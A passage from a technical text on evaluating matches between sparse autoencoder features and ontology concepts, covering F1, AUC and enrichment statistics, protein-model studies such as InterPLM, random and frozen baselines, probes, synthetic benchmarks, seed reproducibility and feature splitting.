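The simplest threshold is zero, which counts any activation as firing. A higher one ignores weak activations, which may have little to do with the feature's main meaning. Features also differ in scale, so an activation of 3 can be strong for one feature and weak for another. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), a study of protein features, therefore divides each feature's activations by their maximum over 50,000 proteins. For every pair of feature and concept, it tests thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and keeps the one with the highest F1. The maximum depends on a single extreme input, so dividing by a high percentile would probably give a steadier scale.

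Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If a higher threshold removed all 10 of feature A's false alarms but also 30 of its correct firings, its precision for type 2 diabetes would rise to 1, its recall would fall to 0.67, and its F1 would fall from 0.92 to 0.80.

Tuning the threshold separately for each pair of feature and concept can let one feature match both a general concept and a more specific one. For example, a feature that activates weakly on every kind of diabetes and strongly on type 2 would match "diabetes" at a low threshold and "type 2 diabetes" at a high one. Both matches could be real, but neither would mean much without its threshold, so any list of results should give the threshold for each match.

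### F1, AUC and enrichment tests

The table adds two more imaginary features to the example, one broad and one vague. The broad feature fires on all 200 diabetes spans and on 180 others. The vague feature fires on 500 spans, of which only 30 concern diabetes. For the AUC column, each feature is either on or off. The last column is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | Overlap relative to chance |
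|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A and type 2 diabetes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 76 times |
| Feature A and diabetes | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 46 times |
| Broad feature and diabetes | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 26 times |
| Vague feature and diabetes | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 3 times |

F1 doesn't show which kind of error a feature makes. Feature A misses nearly half of the diabetes concept, and the broad feature fires on nearly as much unrelated text as relevant text, yet both have the same F1 for diabetes. Precision and recall distinguish these errors, so they should accompany every F1.

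F1 also depends on how much unrelated text is in the collection. If there were ten times as much and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, feature A would fire wrongly on 100 spans instead of 10, and its F1 for type 2 diabetes would drop from 0.92 to 0.67. Its AUC would not change. So an F1 from a collection where half the spans concern diabetes can't be compared with one from ordinary hospital notes.

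AUC has the opposite fault. False alarms barely lower it when a concept is rare, so the broad feature gets 0.99. Missed spans also lower it only modestly when features are sparse, because if a feature doesn't fire on a diabetes span, it still gets half a point for every unrelated span on which it doesn't fire. Missing 45% of the diabetes spans therefore lowers feature A's AUC by only about 0.22. AUC is useful for comparing the same feature across collections, or for checking whether a low F1 comes from a badly chosen threshold, but a high AUC for a rare concept isn't enough to establish a match.

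Enrichment tests answer a weaker question, namely whether a feature and a concept overlap more than they would by chance. Biologists have long used them to see whether a list of genes has something in common. The usual choice is Fisher's exact test. If a concept applies to $K$ of $N$ items and a feature picks out $n$ of them, the probability of an overlap of at least $k$ by chance is

$$p = \sum_{x \ge k} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

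The vague feature in the table shares 30 spans with diabetes, when 10 would be expected by chance. Its p-value is below one in a million, even though 94% of its firings are unrelated to diabetes. With enough data, even a loose relation can produce a small p-value, so a small p-value shows only that some relation exists.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied the test to features of Geneformer and scGPT, which read the genes active in a cell instead of text. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each feature with gene sets from the Gene Ontology and four other databases. A correction for multiple testing kept the expected share of false links at 5%. 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's were linked to at least one gene set, and the linked Geneformer features had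 nearly eight links each.

These percentages are hard to compare with shares based on F1. Suppose 5 of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a set of 200, out of 20,000 genes. The p-value is roughly one in a million, which would remain significant after correction for thousands of gene sets. Yet three-quarters of the feature's top genes are outside the set, and 195 of the set's genes are not among the feature's top 20. Kendiukhov also tested one layer of scGPT for links to 56 cell types, and 99% of the features passed, so this test can't separate clear features from vague ones.

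*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) found a similar pattern with multiDGD, another model of gene activity. For each feature, Schuster compared the cells that activated it most strongly with cells that didn't activate it at all, then tested the genes that differed for enriched Gene Ontology terms. At a cut-off of p < 0.01, 82% of the active features were linked to at least one term, and those features had about 95 terms each on average. The most common terms were broad ones about immune responses and signalling, and some were linked to more than 2,500 features. At that cut-off, testing 2,500 unrelated terms without a correction could produce about 25 links per feature by chance. An enrichment test is a reasonable first screen for candidates, but matches should then be chosen using F1, along with its precision and recall.

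### InterPLM's matches with Swiss-Prot

InterPLM is the clearest large-scale example of matching by F1. Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model that reads amino acids as a text model reads tokens. The model has six layers of 320 neurons each. They trained 20 SAEs per layer, each with 10,240 features, using activations from 5 million proteins.

The labels came from Swiss-Prot, whose curators mark where in a protein each binding site, chemical modification or domain lies. A domain is a part of a protein with its own structure or function, often hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 labelled proteins and split them equally into a validation set and a test set. They kept concepts that appeared in more than 10 separate regions or on more than 1,500 amino acids of the validation set, and evaluated 433 concepts. For each SAE, they found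 the highest F1 that any feature reached on each concept, using part of the validation set, and averaged these scores across concepts. They then chose the SAE with the highest average in each layer.

A feature counted as matched if its F1 with some concept exceeded 0.5 on both the validation and test sets. SAEs had up to 2,548 matched features in a layer, covering up to 143 concepts. The model's own neurons, scored the same way, had at most 46 matches, covering 15 concepts. These counts come from the 2024 preprint; another version of the *InterPLM* abstract gives only "thousands" of features and "hundreds" of concepts.

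Some apparent errors came from missing labels. One feature, f/939, fires on a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. It also fired strongly on one protein without that label, but InterPro, another database, records a Nudix motif there. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out that an ordinary search for similar sequences might have found the same gap. That affects how useful the feature is to biologists, but the firing was probably correct either way, and the feature's measured precision was too low.

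### Is recall per domain too generous?

Simon and Zou score features using an unusual definition of recall. Feature f/7653 fires on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which belong to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All its firings on the 45 such proteins in the test set are correct, so its precision is 1.0. But the domains are so long that two positions make up only about 1% of each, so its recall is 0.011. The ordinary F1 is therefore 0.02, which greatly understates how reliable the feature is.

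To avoid this, Simon and Zou counted precision per amino acid but recall per domain. A domain counts as found if the feature fires correctly anywhere in it. The feature f/7653 fires in every domain tested, so its adjusted recall is 1.0. Its F1 is also 1.0.

The adjustment makes high recall easy to reach. A feature that fires at random on 2% of amino acids will fire at least once in a 180-amino-acid domain 97% of the time. When recall is 1, F1 equals $2P/(1+P)$, where $P$ is precision, and this exceeds 0.5 when $P$ exceeds one third. A feature can therefore count as matched to a domain even if nearly two-thirds of its firings are outside it.

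A precision of one third is still hard to reach for rare domains. If a domain makes up 1% of all the amino acids in the data, a feature has to fire about 50 times as often inside it as outside, which a random feature would not do. Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights and found no matches under the same definition, so lenient recall alone doesn't produce matches.

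The mixture of units is more worrying. Imagine a feature that fires on all 180 amino acids in each of 10 instances of a domain, and on one amino acid in each of 500 unrelated proteins. It has 1,800 correct firings and 500 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.78. Its adjusted recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.88. But it fires in 510 places, only 10 of which contain the domain. Counting each continuous run of firings as one prediction would reduce its precision to 0.02.

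Adjusted recall can also hide that a feature is narrower than the concept. Suppose the 200 diabetes spans come from review articles that each discuss type 2 at least once, and feature A fires in every article. If an article counts as fully recalled when the feature fires on one of its spans, feature A's recall for diabetes rises from 0.55 to 1 and its F1 from 0.69 to 0.96, even though it never fires on type 1.

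The adjustment is therefore acceptable for showing that a feature reliably detects something within a domain, but too lenient for claiming that the feature corresponds to the whole domain. It would be better to count both precision and recall by region and to report the ordinary recall next to the adjusted one. For text, counting recall per mention is much less risky because a mention is usually only a few tokens long. Counting it per document would cause the same problems that long domains do.

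### Coverage and labelled share

Coverage is the share of tested concepts that have a matching feature, and the labelled share is the share of features that have a matching concept. The two can differ greatly. If 500 of 1,000 features match diabetes and the rest match nothing, the labelled share is 50%, but only one concept has a match. If a dictionary of 100,000 features contains one good match for each of the 300 tested concepts, coverage is 100%, but the labelled share is 0.3%.

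InterPLM reports three features that match the same concept, the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which are proteins that carry nutrients into bacteria. One feature has an F1 of 0.998 and fires almost exclusively on these barrels. The other two also fire on other barrel-shaped proteins and have F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. All three increase the share of features with a label, but together they cover only one concept.

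The distinction also changes how large InterPLM's advantage over neurons looks. The SAEs had 55 times as many matches, but also 32 times as many units. At best, 25% of features and 14% of neurons were labelled, and Simon and Zou put the share below 20% across layers. The difference in coverage was much larger, with features matching 33% of concepts and neurons matching 3%. The SAEs' main benefit was therefore matching many concepts for which no neuron was selective enough.

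Two later studies can be compared with InterPLM, although each of the three used a different list of concepts. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied InterPLM's scoring to the smallest ESM-2 and to a version with 3 billion parameters. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained the general-purpose chat model Qwen3-8B to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. The resulting model receives its description of each amino acid from ESM-C, a protein language model. Lu and colleagues trained SAEs on these inputs and on the internal vectors that RumiFold uses when it answers.

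| Model and type of SAE | Features per SAE | Labelled share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters, L1 penalty | 10,240 | 25% in the best layer | 143 of 433 concepts (33%) |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters, TopK | 20,480 | at most 4% | 95 of 476 (20%) |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters, TopK | 20,480 | at most 12% | 233 of 476 (49%) |
| ESM-C, TopK | 16,384 | 21.3% | 61 of 389 (16%) |
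| RumiFold, TopK | 16,384 | 13.7% | 118 of 389 (30%) |

The "at most" figures are upper bounds because Parsan and colleagues counted matching pairs, and one feature can belong to several pairs. Their Matryoshka SAEs did equally well on the large model, covering 233 concepts, but covered only 72 on the small one. The larger model's advantage was greatest for domains, where coverage rose from 20–28% to about 76%. Even in the larger model, only 5 or 6 of 37 short motifs had a match, so a single coverage figure can hide large differences between kinds of concept.

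The first two rows of the table cover the same model and scoring method, but their results differ widely. Simon and Zou selected the best of 20 SAEs per layer by how well they matched concepts, which would tend to raise their figures. The studies also used different types of SAE and different dictionary sizes, so it isn't clear how much each choice contributed. Differences between studies are therefore weak evidence that one model represents more concepts than another. Parsan and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes is stronger evidence because they scored both the same way.

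Lu and colleagues used a different rule. They labelled a feature with a concept only if it predicted that concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. They tested 562 concepts that apply to particular amino acids and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. In RumiFold, 13.7% of the active features passed, compared with 1.1% of the features in an untrained dictionary. If chance matches are equally common in the trained dictionary, they account for about one in twelve of its labels. A feature can pass without matching its concept closely, but some matches are close. For example, a feature for the histidines that bind ubiquinone has an F1 of 0.96.

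RumiFold also shows that a dictionary with a higher labelled share can have lower coverage. A larger share of the ESM-C features have labels, but they cover about half as many of the 389 concepts for domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites. Most of the labelled ESM-C features detect protein families, which raises the labelled share without covering any of those concepts. Someone looking for a feature for a particular binding site would do better with RumiFold's dictionary.

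Both measures depend on the list of concepts, and a short list leaves many good features without a label. For instance, the main database of short motifs in the proteins of animals, plants and fungi had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

Two dictionaries can cover the same concepts without having similar features. All 2,499 Gene Ontology terms that Schuster linked to features of multiDGD were also linked to features of Geneformer. But when Schuster paired the two models' features one to one, according to the terms they shared, the similarity was only 0.16. If the criterion for a link is loose enough, almost any large dictionary will cover the same concepts.

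### Choosing the best of millions of pairs

InterPLM's 10,240 features and 433 concepts make 4.4 million pairs in each layer, and scoring each pair at five thresholds gives 22 million scores. Some will be high by luck, especially for rare concepts. Suppose every feature fires on two random spans out of 10,000 and every concept applies to two. A given pair has a 1 in 2,500 chance of sharing a span, and one shared span is enough for an F1 of at least 0.5. Among 4.4 million pairs, that produces nearly 1,800 matches by chance alone. If the researcher checks these pairs on another 10,000 spans, on average fewer than one will match again.

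Luck also inflates the highest score among features that really are related to a concept. Suppose 50 features all have a true F1 of 0.60 for diabetes, and sampling error gives their measured scores a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will be around 0.71 on average. On new data, that feature's score will tend to fall back to 0.60, so reporting the original score would overstate the match.

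Simon and Zou handled both problems by finding the best feature for each concept on a validation set of proteins, then reporting that feature's F1 on a separate test set. Searching for a new best feature on the test set would have brought the inflation back. The same rule applies to everything else a researcher tunes, including the threshold, the layer and the choice of SAE.

A random split isn't always enough, because related items can end up on both sides of it. Simon and Zou sampled their proteins at random, but proteins from one family often have very similar sequences, so a feature that recognises a single family could score well in both halves without representing the broader concept. Lu and colleagues found that many test proteins in their function-prediction benchmarks had close relatives in the training data, so they reported results separately for less similar proteins. Hospital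 notes about one patient also tend to repeat the same phrases, so all of a patient's notes should go into the same set.

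## Baselines and controls for a matching score

A matching score needs baselines to beat and a ceiling for comparison. Suppose the best feature for type 2 diabetes has an F1 of 0.70 on new text. If a random direction in the model's activations also reaches 0.70, training the SAE contributed nothing to the match. If a classifier trained on the same activations with diabetes labels reaches only 0.72, the feature is close to the best score those activations allow.

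| Control | Role | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | baseline | whether the SAE improves on units the model already has |
| An SAE that is untrained or has parts frozen at random values | baseline | whether training the SAE mattered |
| An SAE on a model with shuffled or random weights | baseline | whether training the model mattered |
| Difference of means | ceiling | how well one direction can do when labels define it |
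| Supervised probe | ceiling | how much of the concept a classifier can read from the activations |

Each control should go through the same steps as the real features, including the search for thresholds and the choice of the best match on a selection set. Simon and Zou did this for neurons by scaling their values to between 0 and 1 and passing them through a dummy SAE that copies its input. The features still far outnumbered the neurons, which gave them more chances of a high best-match score, so it would help to also score a random sample of features equal in number to the neurons. Also, only high values counted as firing, so a neuron that drops sharply whenever a concept is present couldn't match it. Scoring each neuron a second time with its sign reversed would fix that.

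### Models that have learned nothing

Running the same comparison on a model with random weights shows which matches come from the input alone. In Simon and Zou's copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. Random weights still give each token (here, an amino acid) its own vector, so an SAE can recover the token's identity. To recognise a binding site, the model has to learn to combine information from several amino acids.

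Text models show a similar pattern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which marked tokens activate the feature. In the larger models, these explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. Scores fell nearly to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The random models' features mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

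This matters more for text ontologies than the protein result suggests. Many medical concepts have a name that means nothing else. A feature that fires on "metformin" will match the concept of metformin, even in a model that has never learned what the drug does. An SAE trained on a text model with random weights would therefore probably match many concepts that have one distinctive name, but few that have varied names or depend on context. It makes sense to report scores for the two groups separately.

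A quicker check is to find, for each concept, the single word whose occurrences best predict the label, and score that word as if it were a feature. If the learned feature scores no higher, it may only be detecting the word. A feature that fires on "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction" would easily outscore any one of those terms.

### SAEs with frozen parts

It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such variants:

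- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but only within about 37 degrees of its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

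The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The frozen variants came close to fully trained SAEs on three standard tests. The interpretability test measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini, given a description of a feature, can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't. The frozen variants scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. On sparse probing, which here measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept from one feature, the frozen variants scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. The causal editing test measures how well changing feature activations alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The frozen variants scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

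The next table gives average results over three seeds for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
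| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap was sometimes larger, as at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 on probing and the best frozen version scored 0.74. Still, the frozen variants did far better than random directions would be expected to, so good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

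The results are weaker evidence about ontology matching. The probing tasks concern broad categories such as professions, sentiment and news topics, and random guessing scores 0.50. Suppose a feature classifies 69% of positive and 69% of negative cases correctly. On text where 1% of spans concern the concept, its precision would be about 0.02 and its F1 about 0.04. A feature that classifies 72% of each correctly would have an F1 of about 0.05. Neither feature would count as a match, so a near-tie on the probing tasks doesn't mean that random features would match ICD or SNOMED CT concepts equally well.

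Matching also depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both kinds of frozen-decoder SAE still learn an encoder, so their features could learn to fire on a concept even though their decoder directions are nearly random. If a feature in such an SAE matched diabetes, the match would not necessarily be due to chance. The frozen-encoder SAE is therefore the fairer baseline for matching, and it did worst of the three on single-feature probing in the table.

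Lu and colleagues' comparison on RumiFold is closer to a direct test. Training the SAE clearly mattered there, since features of the untrained dictionary received labels only about a twelfth as often. The equivalent for text would be to train a frozen-encoder SAE and count its matches with SNOMED CT at the same F1 threshold. The control dictionary should have as many features as the real one, because chance matches become more common as a dictionary grows.

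The results from the frozen SAEs are consistent with those from the shuffled protein model. Frozen SAEs take their input from a trained model, whose activations already separate many concepts, so even a random direction can pick up some of that separation. Shuffling the model's weights destroys the separation.

### Ceilings from labelled data

The simplest way to build a detector from labels is to take the average activation vector on spans where the concept applies and subtract the average on all other spans:

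$$d_C = \bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}, \qquad s(x) = d_C \cdot x$$

A span counts as positive when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold chosen on the selection set. A probe learns its direction instead. The usual choice is logistic regression, which fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the concept applies and close to 0 otherwise. The probe can learn to ignore things that merely accompany diabetes in the training text, such as general medical vocabulary, if they don't help to predict the label. The difference of means can't. On the other hand, a probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights to fit, which is a lot for a concept with 20 labelled mentions, while the difference of means only requires two averages. Rare concepts should have both.

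A feature can score lower than detectors trained on the labels and still be a good match, because SAE training doesn't use the labels. The size of the gap is what matters. If the feature has an F1 of 0.65 and a probe has 0.70, the dictionary has captured most of what the probe can detect in the activations. If the probe has 0.95, the activations contain much of the concept that the feature misses.

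Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the model's activations directly.

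To avoid choosing methods by their test results, one study picked the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed in kind from the training text.

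In one of these harder tests, extra features made an SAE probe worse. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences written in a different language from its training sentences. It used eight features, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments, and keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the AUC by 0.024. An ontology match avoids this problem by using a single feature. But a single feature usually detects a concept less well than a combination does, so the match will probably fall further below the ceiling than these probes did.

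*Position* (2025), a response to such negative results, accepts that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. That supports examining features that match nothing in an ontology, but a probe is usually the better tool for detecting an existing ICD code. Newer SAEs haven't changed this much. The designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) outperform the available alternatives on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but improve only marginally on the 113 tasks.

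### Data with known features

Matching procedures are hard to test on a real language model because nobody knows the model's true features. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the researcher decides which features exist and when they fire. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 3,200 features and the right sparsity.

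In a test on artificial data where some true features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE architectures explained 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. TopK's advantage seems particular to this artificial setting, because frozen versions of it remained competitive with the trained one on Gemma-2-2B. The percentages aren't estimates for real models, but the bias towards frequent features is a concern for ontologies, because most of their concepts are rare.

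*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Most features belong to a hierarchy in which a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, because SAEs trained on real models also have fewer features than the model is thought to have.

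A researcher can treat the true features as an ontology with perfect labels, match SAE features to them by F1, and use the known directions to check which matches are right. This gives the F1 threshold above which most matches are genuine. Repeating the test with labels removed and added at the error rates of a real dataset shows how far the threshold should move. Even a good SAE can have low coverage on this benchmark, because if each of its 4,096 features tracks a single true feature, coverage can't exceed 25%.

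The best SAEs on the benchmark reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So current SAEs score lower than a probe even when the labels are perfect and the true features are directions by design. Letting more features be active at once raised recall and lowered precision, so matching scores should be compared only between dictionaries with similar sparsity.

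The benchmark is less reliable for choosing an SAE. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, but did worst of four architectures when Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery. TopK did best in that comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say they don't know how much correlation or hierarchy a real model has, so a threshold calibrated this way is only a starting point.

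### Do the same features come back?

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

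Features that appear with only one seed can still be intelligible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activations well (0.865 out of 1). Its nearest partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher matching features to a legal ontology would have found this good candidate with only one of the two seeds.

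More features reappear when the definition of a match is looser. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. ReLU SAEs were more consistent, with corresponding figures of 81% and 0.3%, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

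On average, the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and they were more likely to respond to surface details such as word fragments. As a group, however, they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Different runs seem to divide the same part of the activation space differently, so a model may represent a rare concept even if no single feature matches it in a particular run. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but explanations could still score highly, so measuring stability can reveal a problem that explanation scores miss.

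The amount of training data also affects how many features two SAEs share. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features also found in the reference rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. But SAEs trained on little data were already close to the reference on reconstruction and single-feature probing.

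Those overall scores can hide large differences between individual features. In one pair of ReLU SAEs, a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer and disease, was matched with a reference feature for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study examines individual features, as ontology matching does.

When an SAE is retrained with a new seed, recovering the exact same direction matters less for matching than having some feature that matches the concept. To test for this, one can train several SAEs that differ only in their seed, choose each concept's best feature separately in each SAE, and score it on the reporting set. If a concept's scores are 0.71, 0.68, 0.12, 0.70 and 0.09, the model probably represents the concept, but only three of the five SAEs find it, so a single run could have shown either a match or a gap.

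Coverage should be averaged over runs, because pooling them gives a much higher figure. If each run has an independent 40% chance of finding any given concept, five runs together will find about 92% of the concepts. Public SAEs may not be suitable for this check. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

### A minimum set of controls

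A study that matches the features of a text model to an ontology should include at least the following:

1. Score the model's neurons, with both signs, and the best single word for each concept. Neither requires any training.
2. Fit a difference of means and a logistic regression probe for each concept, and print their F1 scores next to the feature's.
3. Train an SAE with a frozen encoder on the same data, with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The number of matches it finds is a rough estimate of how many of the real SAE's matches could be luck.
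4. Train an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and report separately the concepts that it also matches.
5. Retrain the real SAE with at least two more seeds, and report in how many runs each concept has a match.

This means training four extra SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one GPU, so all four would take about two days for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Calibrating the F1 threshold on synthetic data adds little time, since an SAE for SynthSAEBench trains in 15 to 20 minutes. If that is too much compute, the single-word baseline and the probe should come first, because they need almost none and can be computed for public SAEs that the researcher can't retrain.

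## Concepts split across several features and features broader than a concept

In the diabetes example, feature A fires on most mentions of type 2 diabetes, but its F1 for diabetes in general is only 0.69 because it never fires on the other types. A researcher who looks only at the best feature would conclude that the dictionary represents diabetes poorly, although other features may cover the rest of the concept. Other features are too broad and cover several concepts that the ontology separates. In both cases, one-to-one matching understates how well the dictionary and the ontology correspond, because the feature and the concept differ in granularity.

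### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same activations from a one-layer language model. For example, the SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64 text, which encodes arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which together seemed to fire wherever the single one did, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. They named this feature splitting.

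One of the three features fires more on letters, another fires more on digits, and the third fires on base64 strings that encode readable text. The split between letters and digits probably comes from the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. A token made of digits is therefore never followed by another, and the digit feature raises the probability of digits much less than the letter feature does.

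Other features split by context. The smallest SAE had a feature that fired mostly on "the" in mathematical text and made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The largest of the three had separate features for "the" in machine-learning text (followed by "dataset" or "classifier") and in abstract algebra ("quotient" or "subgroup"). No ontology has an entry for "the" in machine-learning text. The features also didn't form a neat tree, because features in one SAE could both split and merge to form those in the next.

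The sparsity penalty helps explain why splitting happens. Suppose a model represents type 2 diabetes as the sum of two directions of length one, at right angles to each other: $d$ for diabetes and $t$ for type 2. An SAE can rebuild this vector with two features or with one feature that points along the sum. The penalties are

$$\underbrace{1 + 1 = 2}_{\text{two features}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\lVert d + t \rVert_2 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41}_{\text{one combined feature}}$$

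Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined feature if the dictionary is large enough. Training a TopK SAE also favours the combined feature, because it takes up one of the *k* places instead of two. A large dictionary may therefore contain a feature for type 2 diabetes even if the model represents the two parts separately.

Recent theory supports this explanation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the training objective can reward splitting even when the underlying features don't come in coarse and fine versions. The review found no study showing that the split features it discusses play separate causal roles. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, the different features for "the" make different next words more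 likely, so some splits reflect differences in the model's predictions. But a split alone is weak evidence about how a model organises a concept.

### No dictionary size gives a definitive list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, a researcher could train a large enough SAE and compare its features with the ontology. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

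To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carries information that SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now includes it twice. Such a feature can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine similarity between feature directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2 Small, they classed a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In Gemma-2-2B, the best cut-off was 0.4.

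They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the novel features to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. Between SAEs of the same size, only 6% of features lacked a counterpart, so random variation in training explains little of the difference. (Paulo and Belrose found far more features without a partner, but they required one-to-one pairs that agreed on both encoder and decoder.)

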